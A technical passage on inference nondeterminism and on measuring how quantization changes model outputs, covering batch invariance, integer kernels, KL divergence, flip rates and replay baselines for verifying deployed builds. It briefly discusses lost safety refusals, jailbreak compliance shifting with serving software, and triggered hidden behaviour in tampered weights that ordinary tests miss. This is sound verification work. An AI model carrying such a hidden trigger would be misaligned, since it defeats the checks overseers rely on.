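Language models usually run in the less precise bfloat16, where much smaller sums show the same effect. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1.0 one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1.0 both times. In 32-bit arithmetic both orders give the same answer.

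Every value that a layer computes is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, which can be added in many different orders. Rounding makes the result depend on the order, but the differences are normally tiny. They change an answer only when the top two options have nearly equal scores, but this will happen for some tokens when a language model writes a thousand of them. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so later tokens can differ too.

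### The effect of other people's requests

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He argues that these differences arise because the server processes a request with a different group of other requests each time. Given an identical group, the server would produce the same results. Many engineers instead blame parallel threads that finish in a different order on each run. The results of some GPU operations do depend on that order, but according to He, the kernels that compute a language model's output rarely add numbers in order of arrival. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time.

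Batch size depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, the kernel can give each of the GPU's cores whole sums. With a small batch, there are too few sums to keep all the cores busy, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and adds the parts at the end. It may also switch to a different hardware instruction, which adds numbers in a different order. Either change can alter the last bits of a result, although no information passes from one user's request to another's.

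Horace He measured how much a model's output varies between identical requests by sending Qwen3-235B the same prompt, a request to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times. He used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the token with the highest logit, so random sampling played no part. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two runs chosen at random would match in full less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When He replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts were the same.

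Outputs can also vary when the server processes a long prompt in several chunks, or reuses stored work from an earlier request that began with the same words, because both change how the attention kernel groups its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test of this with the serving program SGLang and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In one part, engineers cut prompts of different lengths from one long text and put them into random batches. Across 50 trials, the 2,048-token case produced between 10 and 18 different outputs, depending on the attention kernel, while a single prompt run at varying batch sizes produced only three or four. An engineer who varies the batch size but uses only short, unrelated prompts may therefore underestimate the variation in production.

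The output of a mixture-of-experts model can depend on the batch in another way. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can take. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experts that process a token can then depend on the other requests in the batch. The effect can be larger than a rounding difference, because the token passes through different weights. It doesn't occur in every system. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and the batch-invariant kernels removed all the variation that He had observed.

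### Chips, layouts and number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the same model's outputs vary across hardware an ordinary laboratory might use. They ran four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of Nvidia GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They tested each configuration in bfloat16 and in standard 16-bit and 32-bit floating point.

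DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a model trained to reason at length. More than 90% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems differed somewhere between configurations in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for this model and an ordinary one.

| Model and test | bfloat16 | 16-bit floating point | 32-bit floating point |
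|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The 9.15 is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point, even though nearly all its answers changed in some way, because changes for better and worse mostly cancelled out. Answer length was less stable. On AIME'24, the length of the reasoning model's answer to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens, compared with about 200 for the ordinary model.

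In one example, the two leading candidates for the next word were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In another configuration, they were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, and the answers diverged there. Yuan and colleagues found that such near-ties are common in reasoning models. Long answers also have more points where they can diverge.

Running on four GPUs generally produced more variation in the token probabilities than running on two. This is plausible because each GPU in a parallel layout computes part of a sum, and the system then has to add the parts. Results varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, and more with smaller batches than with larger ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest an explanation for the batch-size effect but do not test it. They also attribute the variation to thread timing, an explanation that He rejects. Their experiment can't settle the disagreement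 because it compares different configurations and doesn't measure repeated runs of the same one.

Software can matter more than any of this hardware. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on one type of GPU with six serving programs, using the same weights, 16-bit floating point, greedy decoding and one request at a time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with the reference program, Hugging Face's transformers, and 61.9% with Ollama. The two programs gave different final answers to more than 360 of the 1,319 questions.

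Most of this gap came from hidden settings. By default, Ollama penalizes words that the model has already used, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added a start-of-text marker to prompts that Pape and colleagues had already formatted, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. An operator who finds settings like these during a replay should correct them, because if they were counted as baseline variation, the check would miss faults of the same size.

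Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues aligned the settings. Turning off the reuse of earlier prompts changed the same model's score on 198 science questions by 3.5 points in Ollama and by half a point in the opposite direction in llama.cpp. Another program, LMDeploy, was not fully repeatable because, when two tokens had exactly equal logits, it chose whichever one its parallel threads happened to return. The reference always chose the token with the lower number. Exact ties are more common in 16-bit formats because they can represent fewer values.

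Repeating the tests under a single program would not have exposed most of these differences. Pape and colleagues ran every combination with 12 random seeds, and on the mathematics, science and coding tests most programs produced exactly the same score each time, but the scores differed between programs. The choice of program also changed the rate at which one model complied with prompts designed to defeat its safety training by 8.9 percentage points. An operator who approves a build under one serving program and deploys it under another therefore has to compare the two programs directly, even if each gives stable results.

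### Equivalence classes and remaining precision

Many configurations are repeatable, so an engineer can group those with bitwise identical outputs into an *equivalence class*. The concept comes from work on image classifiers by Alexander Schlögl and his colleagues at the University of Innsbruck. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) shows an image that was labelled a shirt with confidence 0.50000011 on two Intel processors, but a coat with confidence 0.49999996 on an AMD processor. For a clearer image, the label was the same on all three processors, and the AMD confidence differed only in the eighth decimal place.

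Schlögl and colleagues tested 75 platforms. On CPUs, the main cause of differences was SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. A processor with wider instructions groups the numbers differently and so adds them in a different order. On GPUs, the main cause was that the framework chooses an algorithm for each convolution at runtime. Results were sometimes inconsistent even on one platform, so an engineer should not assume every image model is repeatable.

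*Remaining precision* measures how close two different outputs are by counting how many leading bits of their mantissas match. The mantissa is the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits. The maximum is 23 stored bits in 32-bit floating point, and a value of 15 usually means that the outputs differ by a few thousandths of a percent. The count can mislead near a power of two, where the stored bits change from all ones to all zeros. For example, the confidences 0.50000011 and 0.49999996 are almost equal but share no leading mantissa bits. Engineers should therefore also check the numerical difference.

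Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, used both measures on four Raspberry Pi computers with three designs of ARM processor. They ran 32-bit and 8-bit versions of a small image classifier on 1,000 images. With the default execution provider, each version gave bitwise identical outputs across all four computers and two releases of the runtime software.

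They then changed only the provider, running the same model on one of the computers with XNNPACK, a library of fast kernels, after confirming that it was in use (a different build had silently fallen back to the default). All 1,000 outputs of the 32-bit model changed, with a mean remaining precision of 14.97 bits, but every image kept its label. The 8-bit model's outputs were still bitwise identical on every image. The operator of such a fleet could therefore treat any differing bit from the 8-bit build as a fault, but could apply the same rule to the 32-bit build only between computers that use the same provider.

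In the 32-bit model, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that the two providers' outputs differed most after the first layer and less after later ones. Pape and colleagues found the opposite in language models, where small differences accumulated from layer to layer. Comparing only final outputs can therefore understate or overstate how much the arithmetic differed in earlier layers.

### Why integer sums can match exactly, and when they don't

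The 8-bit outputs matched because integer addition does not round. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, and the kernels add these products in a 32-bit integer, which holds values up to 2,147,483,647, so a sum of up to 131,071 products always fits. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra put the limit at 131,072, which is one too many if every product takes its largest value. As long as the sum fits, the result is the same however the chip divides up and orders the additions.

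To test this on larger models, they ran two image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, on two ARM processors. Only one of the processors has an instruction that multiplies and adds four pairs of 8-bit numbers at once. On 500 images per model, every output was identical between the two processors. On a subset of 50 images, so was every intermediate result that the runtime made available. The evidence that the processors used different kernels is indirect. On the processor with the instruction, the 8-bit version of ResNet50V2 ran five times as fast as the 32-bit version, while on the other the two versions took about the same time.

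Some x86 processors lack this guarantee. Their 8-bit kernels may use an instruction called PMADDUBSW, which multiplies two pairs of numbers and stores the sum of the two products in only 16 bits. It *saturates*, replacing any sum above 32,767 with 32,767. Suppose a kernel adds the products 18,000, 18,900, −10,000 and −5,000. The correct total is 21,900. If the kernel pairs the two positive products, their sum of 36,900 becomes 32,767, and the total is 17,767. If it pairs each positive product with a negative one, nothing saturates and the total is correct. Two kernels that pair the numbers differently can therefore disagree by far more than a rounding error. Newer x86 processors have instructions, which Intel calls VNNI, that avoid the problem by adding directly in 32 bits.

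Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra take this explanation from Intel's documentation and ran no x86 experiments. They also present it as a limit on the Innsbruck findings, but they describe those findings as concerning 32-bit floating-point models, which don't use this instruction. Saturation explains why 8-bit models can disagree on older x86 machines, but the floating-point differences have to be explained by the usual cause, adding numbers in a different order.

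### Swapping one kernel in a language model

*The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) shows that exact integer sums do not make a whole language model exact. Chen ran 8-bit versions of the language model Qwen3 on one GPU and changed only the kernel that multiplies 8-bit matrices. One kernel came from Nvidia's CUTLASS library, and the other was written in the programming language Triton. A single environment variable selects between them, and the serving program vLLM normally records the choice only in a detailed log.

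On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each kernel reproduced its own text exactly for all eight test prompts after a complete restart. The two kernels never produced the same full text as each other, either on these eight prompts or on 64 prompts in a longer run. On an 8-billion-parameter model, their texts differed on all 16 prompts. An operator who tested only repeatability would have found nothing wrong with either kernel.

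Chen then traced the difference within a layer. Both kernels multiply and add the 8-bit integers exactly. They then convert each total back to an ordinary number by multiplying it by two scales, one for the activations and one for the weights, and round the result to bfloat16. Multiplication rounds too, so the order of the multiplications can change the result. For example, suppose we compute 7 × 1.15 × 1.15 in three-digit decimal arithmetic. If we multiply 7 × 1.15 first, we get 8.05, and multiplying that by 1.15 gives 9.26 after rounding. If we multiply 1.15 × 1.15 first, we get 1.32 after rounding, and multiplying that by 7 gives 9.24.

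When Chen gave both kernels the same integers and scales from the smaller model, their outputs differed in 188 of 196 layers. Only about five values in a million differed, and never by more than one bfloat16 step. Chen then set every scale to a power of two. In binary, multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent, so there is nothing to round. With these scales, the kernels agreed exactly in all 196 layers, and in all 252 layers of the larger model. When Chen rounded the weight scales in the complete models to powers of two, the two kernels also produced identical text for all 8 prompts on the smaller model and all 16 on the larger. This is strong evidence that the scales caused the disagreement. Rounding the scales is not yet a remedy for production, because it changes the model and Chen did not measure the effect on accuracy.

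To count individual changes, Chen used teacher forcing, in which both versions process the same fixed text and predict the next token at each position. The top choice flipped at 769 of 16,384 positions, or 4.7%. Among the tenth of positions with the smallest margins, 34% flipped, and these made up roughly 70% of all flips. No position with a margin above about 9 flipped. A randomly chosen flipped position has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 94% of the time. Harmless kernel differences should therefore produce flips mainly at small margins, and a flip at a large margin is much harder to explain as rounding.

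In the same experiment, Chen also compared each text that a kernel had generated token by token with the same kernel's predictions when it read the finished text in one pass. The top choice differed at 8.6% of positions, nearly twice the rate caused by swapping the kernel. With power-of-two scales the rate fell to 2.9%, and Chen could not find what caused the rest. This matters for replay because recorded answers come from generation, while teacher forcing usually reads the whole text at once. An operator who compares the two without a baseline may blame the deployment for a difference that the replay method introduced.

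These percentages come from one consumer GPU, an RTX 4090, and one family of models, so they don't establish the normal flip rate for other hardware or models. The result does not extend to every 8-bit format. In 8-bit floating point (FP8), Chen found that two kernels disagreed on 8% of output values when each sum had 512 terms and on 53% when it had 32,768. For 8-bit integers, the share was at most eight in a million, but Chen made that comparison only once.

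### Exact reproduction or statistical tolerance

An operator can either remove baseline variation or measure it and allow for it. If a server always gives the same output for the same input, one differing bit is enough to show that something has changed, and the check needs no statistics. Cankaya's 2026 preprint, which Chen reviews, verifies inference with this kind of exact check. The table shows what several methods achieve and their overhead. LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues, stores weights in 16 bits but computes in 32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a less demanding measure that makes outputs in different number formats agree more often.

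| Method | Effect on outputs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM (Thinking Machines Lab) | identical in 1,000 runs of one prompt | 42 seconds instead of 26 for a test load |
| Deterministic mode in SGLang (LMSYS) | identical in every batching test | 24–46% more time with the two faster attention kernels, 34% on average |
| 32-bit arithmetic (Yuan and colleagues) | 2.2% of answers differ across 12 configurations | twice the memory and time of bfloat16 |
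| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | under 3.4% of answers differ | 34% less memory than full 32-bit |
| Measure in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* | agreement improves, with no guarantee of identical outputs | under 4% more delay with up to four requests at a time |

The overheads were measured on different models and loads, so they don't rank the methods precisely. The guarantees also differ. Batch-invariant kernels make outputs independent of the load only while the chip and software stay the same. In September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models or layouts that split a model across more than two GPUs. 32-bit arithmetic makes outputs from different hardware match far more often, but not always.

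Both the production model and the reference also have to use the deterministic mode. If the engineer switches it on only for the reference, production still runs other kernels, and the outputs will still differ. Determinism also doesn't make an answer right, because a server that prepares its images wrongly will produce the same wrong answer every time.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that statistical tolerance will remain necessary where providers use different chips and software. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched between the provider and the checker when both used the same random seed, so the harmless variation to allow for is fairly small. Allowing for it still makes the check less sensitive. When they accepted both A100 and H200 GPUs as correct for one mixture-of-experts model, the harmless differences between the GPUs made it hard to detect a change in sampling temperature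 from 1.0 to 1.1. Detection was much better when both sides used the same H200 setup.

For most language-model services, allowing a tolerance when comparing outputs is the practical choice for routine checks, because few operators will accept a third more computing time on every request to make exact comparison possible. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. An operator can keep one production server that supports this mode and switch the mode on after an alarm. If the server's outputs then match those of a reference running in the same mode, batching probably caused the difference. For 8-bit image classifiers on ARM processors, exact comparison takes no extra computing time and is clearly better.

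### Measuring the baseline

The engineer replays a set of inputs twice through the approved quantized build in one fixed configuration, then changes one factor at a time and compares each result with those from the original configuration.

| Comparison | What changes | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate repeat | nothing | an unrecorded setting, a cache, a race between threads or a run-time choice of algorithm |
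| Repeat after a restart | the server process | a choice of kernel made at start-up |
| Batch | the number and length of the accompanying requests | kernels that are not batch-invariant, or expert routing |
| Stored prompts | reuse of earlier work on or off | a different grouping of sums in attention |
| Chip | another approved chip | different instructions or kernels |
| Layout | the number of chips sharing the model | a different grouping of partial sums |
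| Replay method | generating the text or reading it in one pass | an effect of the check itself |

The immediate repeat should use the same batch, and for most systems the outputs should be bitwise identical. If they aren't, the engineer should find the reason before going on, because the same variation will affect every later comparison. For the batch comparison, the LMSYS test is a good example to follow, since it mixes long and short prompts and includes some that begin with the same text.

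The engineer should also confirm from the run-time log that the intended change took place. If both runs used the same kernel, identical outputs don't show whether two kernels agree. Chen recorded the kernel that ran in each arm of the teacher-forcing test, and the analysis program rejected any comparison without that record.

For each comparison, the engineer should keep the share of outputs that are bitwise identical, the differences in the logits, and the flips with their margins. For generated text, the flips should be measured under teacher forcing, because a comparison of whole texts soon finds no matches and then can't show any further increase in flips. In Chen's experiment, no whole texts matched even though the flip rate was under 5%, so the number of matches would still have been zero if the flip rate had doubled.

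Detecting a rare difference takes many repetitions. In He's experiment, 8 runs in 1,000 took the "New York City" branch. Five repetitions would have had only a 4% chance of including such a run, and a 95% chance would have required about 370. The operator wants to know how the build behaves across its traffic, so it usually makes more sense to replay many different inputs a few times each than one input hundreds of times.

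Changing one factor at a time shows what each contributes, but the combined effect may not equal the sum, so the engineer should also test the combinations that the service uses. Suppose that, out of 10,000 positions, a repeat gives no flips, a different batch gives 90, a different chip gives 120, and changing both gives 160. If a production server recorded as using the original chip later shows 150 flips, that is well above the 90 that a change of batch can explain, but within the range for both changes together. The operator should first check whether the server is still running on the original chip.

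Only approved configurations belong in the baseline. If an engineer includes a server with an unreviewed driver, the baseline will include the effects of any fault in that driver, and the limit the operator derives from the baseline will be too loose. The operator has to repeat the baseline measurement after every approved change to the chips, the serving program or the driver.

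## Measuring what quantization changed

Once the operator knows how much the approved quantized build's outputs vary when the same inputs are replayed, an engineer compares the build with the certified model. The engineer runs both on the same chip, with the same serving program and batch size, so that quantization is as nearly as possible the only difference. The change can be measured in several ways, from comparing bits to comparing test scores, and the choice of measure can affect which of two builds appears to have changed more.

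### Bits and tensors

Bitwise equality is the strictest measure, because if two outputs match in every bit, every other measure of difference is zero for that input. But a quantized build computes with different numbers, so it will fail this test against the certified model on almost every input. A failure also doesn't show how large the difference is. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra point out that even a difference too small to change any label can matter to software that reads the scores, such as an anomaly detector or an audit log. Bitwise equality is therefore more useful for comparing the approved build with the one in production.

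Tensor error measures how far the numbers moved. An engineer can report the largest difference between corresponding values, or the root-mean-square difference, which squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. The largest difference exposes a single badly wrong value that an average would dilute. Cosine similarity treats the two outputs as arrows and measures whether they point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same:

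$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the logit vectors. If a fault halves the logits (2.0, 1.8, 0.1) to (1.0, 0.9, 0.05), the cosine is still 1, although the probability of the top answer has fallen from 51% to 44%. The other two measures can be above zero even when the probabilities haven't changed. If every logit rises by 1, the largest difference is 1, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the gaps between the logits.

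### KL divergence and total variation

To compare what the model would actually answer, the engineer converts the logits to probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far the quantized build's probabilities $q$ are from the certified model's probabilities $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all classes or tokens $v$. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a different value, so a report has to state the direction.

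Suppose quantization changes the logits (2.0, 1.8, 0.1) to (1.9, 1.95, 0.1). The certified model's probabilities are 0.508, 0.416 and 0.076, and the quantized build's are 0.451, 0.474 and 0.075. The three terms of the divergence are 0.0604, −0.0546 and 0.0014, which add up to about 0.007 nats. This is small, but the top answer changes from the first to the second. On another input, suppose the logits change from (5, 1, 0.1) to (4, 1.3, 0.1). The top answer's probability falls from 97.5% to 92.0% and the divergence is about 0.028 nats, four times as large, but the top answer stays the same because its logit is still 2.7 above the next highest, down from 4.

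| Measure | Close call, answer flips | Confident answer, no flip |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit difference | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Root-mean-square difference | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Total variation | 0.058 | 0.055 |

By the first four measures, the input that kept its answer changed more. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

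$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others. It can be almost the same for an input whose answer flips and one whose answer doesn't, so it can't identify a flip on a single input. Over many inputs, however, it is a good guide to how many answers flip.

### From divergence to flips

The flip rate is the share of inputs, or of token positions under teacher forcing, that flip. It is easier to interpret than a divergence, but it misses any change that doesn't cause a flip. If quantization reduces a thousand margins from 3 to 0.1, the flip rate is still zero, although a slightly different kernel could now flip many of those answers. The flip rate also counts a change from one synonym to another the same as a change from "approve" to "reject".

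Reports on quantized language models often give only an average KL divergence, but a reader may want to know how many flips that implies. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of them, using teacher forcing on five collections of text. The copies were made with nine kinds of change, including several quantization methods, removing weights or layers, and adding random noise.

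The fraction of top choices that flipped was close to the total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29, so a total variation of 0.03 means roughly 3% of the top choices changed. Most of the experiments simulated the compression, but Felicio also tested 38 compressed versions of three further models with real kernels. The ratio stayed within its expected band for 37 of them, though it fell below 1 on computer code for two of the models.

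KL divergence is harder to convert into a number of flips because flips grow roughly with its square root. When quantization shifts the logits slightly, the margins change in proportion to the shift, as does the number of answers close enough to flip, but the divergence grows with the square of the shift. Four times the divergence therefore means about twice as many flips. Felicio found that this holds up to about 0.25 nats, which covers rounding to 5–8 bits and most of the 4-bit models. With 2-bit weights, the relation no longer held, and 94% to 100% of the top choices flipped.

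Even within that range, the conversion from divergence to flip rate depends on the model and the text. Dividing the flip rate by the square root of the divergence gave values from 0.130 to 0.565. At an average divergence of 0.01 nats, this means that 1.3% to 5.7% of top choices flipped.

Much of this spread comes from averaging. Suppose two 100-token texts both have an average divergence of 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has a divergence of 0.01 nats, and any of them may flip. In the second, one token has a divergence of 1 nat and the rest have none, so only that token can flip. Mathematics problems are more like the second text, because a few tokens account for most of the divergence.

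This is a problem when someone chooses between builds that different publishers tested on different texts. Felicio took pairs of results from different models and texts in which one flip rate was at least 10% higher than the other. The copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of the pairs, and the lower total variation in 1%. An operator who has both models should count the flips directly and report total variation and KL divergence alongside them.

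Two details of Felicio's method are useful in a replay. First, to save space, Felicio stored probabilities for only the certified model's 64 most likely tokens and combined the rest into one entry. The KL divergence over the full vocabulary was typically only 0.3% higher. Second, Felicio recomputed the last layer in 32 bits for the analysis of margins, because with bfloat16 logits, two tokens were exactly tied for first place at 1.16% of positions in the median case. These ties account for most of the flips when quantization changes the model very little.

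### How accuracy hides flips

The most practical measure is the change in task results, such as the share of questions answered correctly. But as with any repeated benchmark, gains and losses can cancel out.

Suppose an engineer runs 10,000 labelled inputs through both versions. The certified model gets 9,000 right. The quantized build gets 150 of those wrong, but gets 120 right that the certified model got wrong. Accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, from 90.0% to 89.7%, although 270 results have changed.

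McNemar's test is the standard way to decide whether such a loss could be due to chance. It uses only the results that changed. With $b$ changes from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(150-120)^2}{270} \approx 3.33$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.07. If each changed result were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. By the usual 5% convention, the engineer has not shown that accuracy fell.

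The engineer hasn't shown that accuracy stayed the same either. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from zero to 0.6 points, so the test was too small if the application can't tolerate a loss of 0.6 points. With 40,000 inputs and the same rates, the counts would be 600 and 480, and the p-value would be about 0.0003.

McNemar's test also can't show that the two versions behave alike, because it tests only whether gains and losses balance. Suppose another build turns 1,350 right answers wrong and 1,320 wrong answers right. Accuracy again falls by 0.3 points, but the statistic is now 0.34 and the p-value 0.56. The test gives weaker evidence of a difference even though this build changed ten times as many results, so the engineer should report both counts next to the p-value. The test also assumes independent inputs, so it isn't suitable for the separate tokens of one text,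 where neighbouring positions tend to change together.

### Flip rates that researchers have measured

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small image classifier on Raspberry Pi computers and found that 8-bit quantization changed the labels of 27 out of 1,000 images. For two larger networks, it changed 40 of 500 labels (8.0%) with MobileNetV2 and 34 of 500 (6.8%) with ResNet50V2. For each network, the same images changed labels on both processors, so the hardware did not contribute to these changes.

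The 27 flips were concentrated on images where the 32-bit model was unsure. Its mean confidence was 0.42 on those images, compared with 0.83 on all 1,000, and no label changed where its confidence exceeded 0.5. A replay runs both models, so it can sort flips by the 32-bit model's confidence, which isn't available on a device in service because the device has only the 8-bit model.

*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary test sets can understate how often a quantized model disagrees with the original. Hu and colleagues quantized eight small and medium-sized networks with TensorFlow Lite and Apple's Core ML, then tested them on the usual test data and on shifted data, such as blurred images or film reviews from another website. On 10,000 handwritten digits, one network and its 8-bit version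 disagreed 14 times. With artificial fog added to the images, they disagreed 542 times, while accuracy changed by only 0.78 points. The shifted data caused more disagreements than the usual data in 82% of the comparisons. In one of them, an animal classifier and its 16-bit version disagreed on 216 images from unfamiliar cameras with no change in accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also found that a small gap between the top two probabilities was the best sign that an input would cause a disagreement. But on one set of colour images, they counted 226 disagreements with a gap above 0.95. All of the high-confidence disagreements came from TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit conversion. An engineer who sees disagreements like these should suspect the conversion before accepting them as an unavoidable effect of quantization. Retraining the original model on the inputs that caused disagreements did not reduce the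 total, because new disagreements appeared elsewhere.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models quantized under six schemes with their 16-bit originals on seven standard tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, which the paper calls flips. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and left the activations in 16, caused almost no flips. Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, and including those would raise the figures on multiple-choice tests by 20–40%.

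Dutta and colleagues explain the balance between gained and lost right answers by the margins, which are smaller when the model is wrong, so its wrong answers change more often. When they quantized the largest Llama 2 chat model to 4 bits with one common method, 5.0% of its right answers on a general-knowledge test changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. On a question with four options, a changed right answer always becomes wrong, but a changed wrong answer has only about one chance in three of becoming right if the new option is random. If such a model gets 600 questions right and 400 wrong, it loses 30 right answers and changes about 53 wrong ones. If a third of those become right, it gains about 18, so accuracy falls by 1.2 points. In practice the gain was usually larger, because a model's second choice is right more often than a random option.

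The number of bits was again a poor guide to how many answers changed. For one 34-billion-parameter model, one 8-bit method changed 1.6% of the correct answers and another changed 36.4%. The amount of change also depended on the task. Two settings of a popular quantization library, one 8-bit and one 4-bit, flipped 12–30% of answers on multi-step school math problems, but quantization flipped only 2–4% on trivia questions.

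Perplexity, the other figure that publishers of quantized models often quote, hides changes in the same way. It depends on the average log-probability of the words in a text. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization mostly acted like symmetrical noise on the individual log-probabilities, raising some and lowering others, so the average can stay the same even when every prediction changes.

### Refusals, long inputs, structured output and other languages

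The flip rate varies so much between tasks that a rate measured on multiple-choice questions can't replace one measured on the behaviour the operator cares about. A few kinds of behaviour need their own inputs and counting methods.

An engineer should count lost refusals, where the quantized build answers a request that the certified model refused, separately from new refusals, where the build refuses a request that the certified model answered, because equal numbers of each leave the overall refusal rate unchanged. A token-level average can also hide a lost refusal. A single token may determine whether an answer begins with "I can't" or "Here is". If that is the only flip in a 200-token refusal, the flip rate is 0.5%, but the user may now get what the certified model withheld. The test set needs borderline requests as well as clearly harmful and clearly harmless ones.

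Even a carefully chosen set of requests may miss the kind of hidden behaviour that Dardini and colleagues described, because that behaviour may appear only in response to a trigger that no ordinary test contains. A low flip rate on refusals therefore does not prove that nobody tampered with the weights.

Long inputs have more places for an error to enter. A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache and rereads them each time it generates a new token. Many services quantize this cache to save memory. An engineer can ask the same question after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of background text and report the flip rate for each length, because a single average would mainly reflect the short requests that make up most ordinary traffic.

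In structured output, such as a form that another program reads, one changed token may add a harmless space or drop a bracket, which can make the whole form unreadable. The share of readable forms is worth reporting, but the engineer also has to compare the forms field by field, because the worst errors, such as an amount of 15,000 in place of 1,500, leave the form readable.

Quantization can degrade a model's output more in other languages than in English if the publisher chose the quantization scales using mainly English text, because activations for other languages may fall outside the expected range. Comparing whole sentences or decisions across languages is fairer than comparing flip rates per token. If a tokenizer splits a sentence into 20 tokens in English and 40 in another language, and each token has an independent 1% chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip is 18% in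 English and 33% in the other language. The test texts should come from native speakers. For this reason, Felicio included questions machine-translated into Portuguese but did not treat them as evidence about a second language.

### Whether a flip matters

Many flips are harmless. If the certified model gave two words almost equal probability, both may be good. Changing the batch or chip may flip the same inputs even without quantization. Some flips correct mistakes. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the model's real task.

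But the inputs on which a model is unsure are often the ones that matter most. A safety filter, for example, has small margins on the requests that are hardest to judge. Other software may also depend on the answers the model gave before quantization.

Dutta and colleagues also found that quantized models with many flips wrote worse answers in a test of open-ended conversation, as judged by GPT-4 and by their own reading. Flips can therefore be a warning sign, but they may not have caused the worse answers, since heavier quantization could cause both.

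In a system that acts repeatedly, small differences in decisions can add up. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) simulated 10,000 encounters between two aircraft. Every second for five minutes, small neural networks advised one aircraft whether to hold its course or turn, and in which direction and how sharply. With 8-bit networks, its path differed from its path with 32-bit networks by an average of 72,104 feet, or nearly 14 miles. Even with 16-bit networks, the average difference was 4,669 feet. A different path isn't necessarily dangerous. In the encounter that the paper shows in detail, the aircraft took another route with 8-bit networks but kept a safe distance, while with 4-bit networks it came within 500 feet of the other aircraft.

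An operator can weight each kind of flip by its consequences. The people responsible for the application should set the weights before anyone sees the results. The table shows invented results for two quantized builds of a safety filter on the same 10,000 requests.

| Change from the certified model | Weight | Build A | Build B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request newly blocked | 1 | 45 | 180 |
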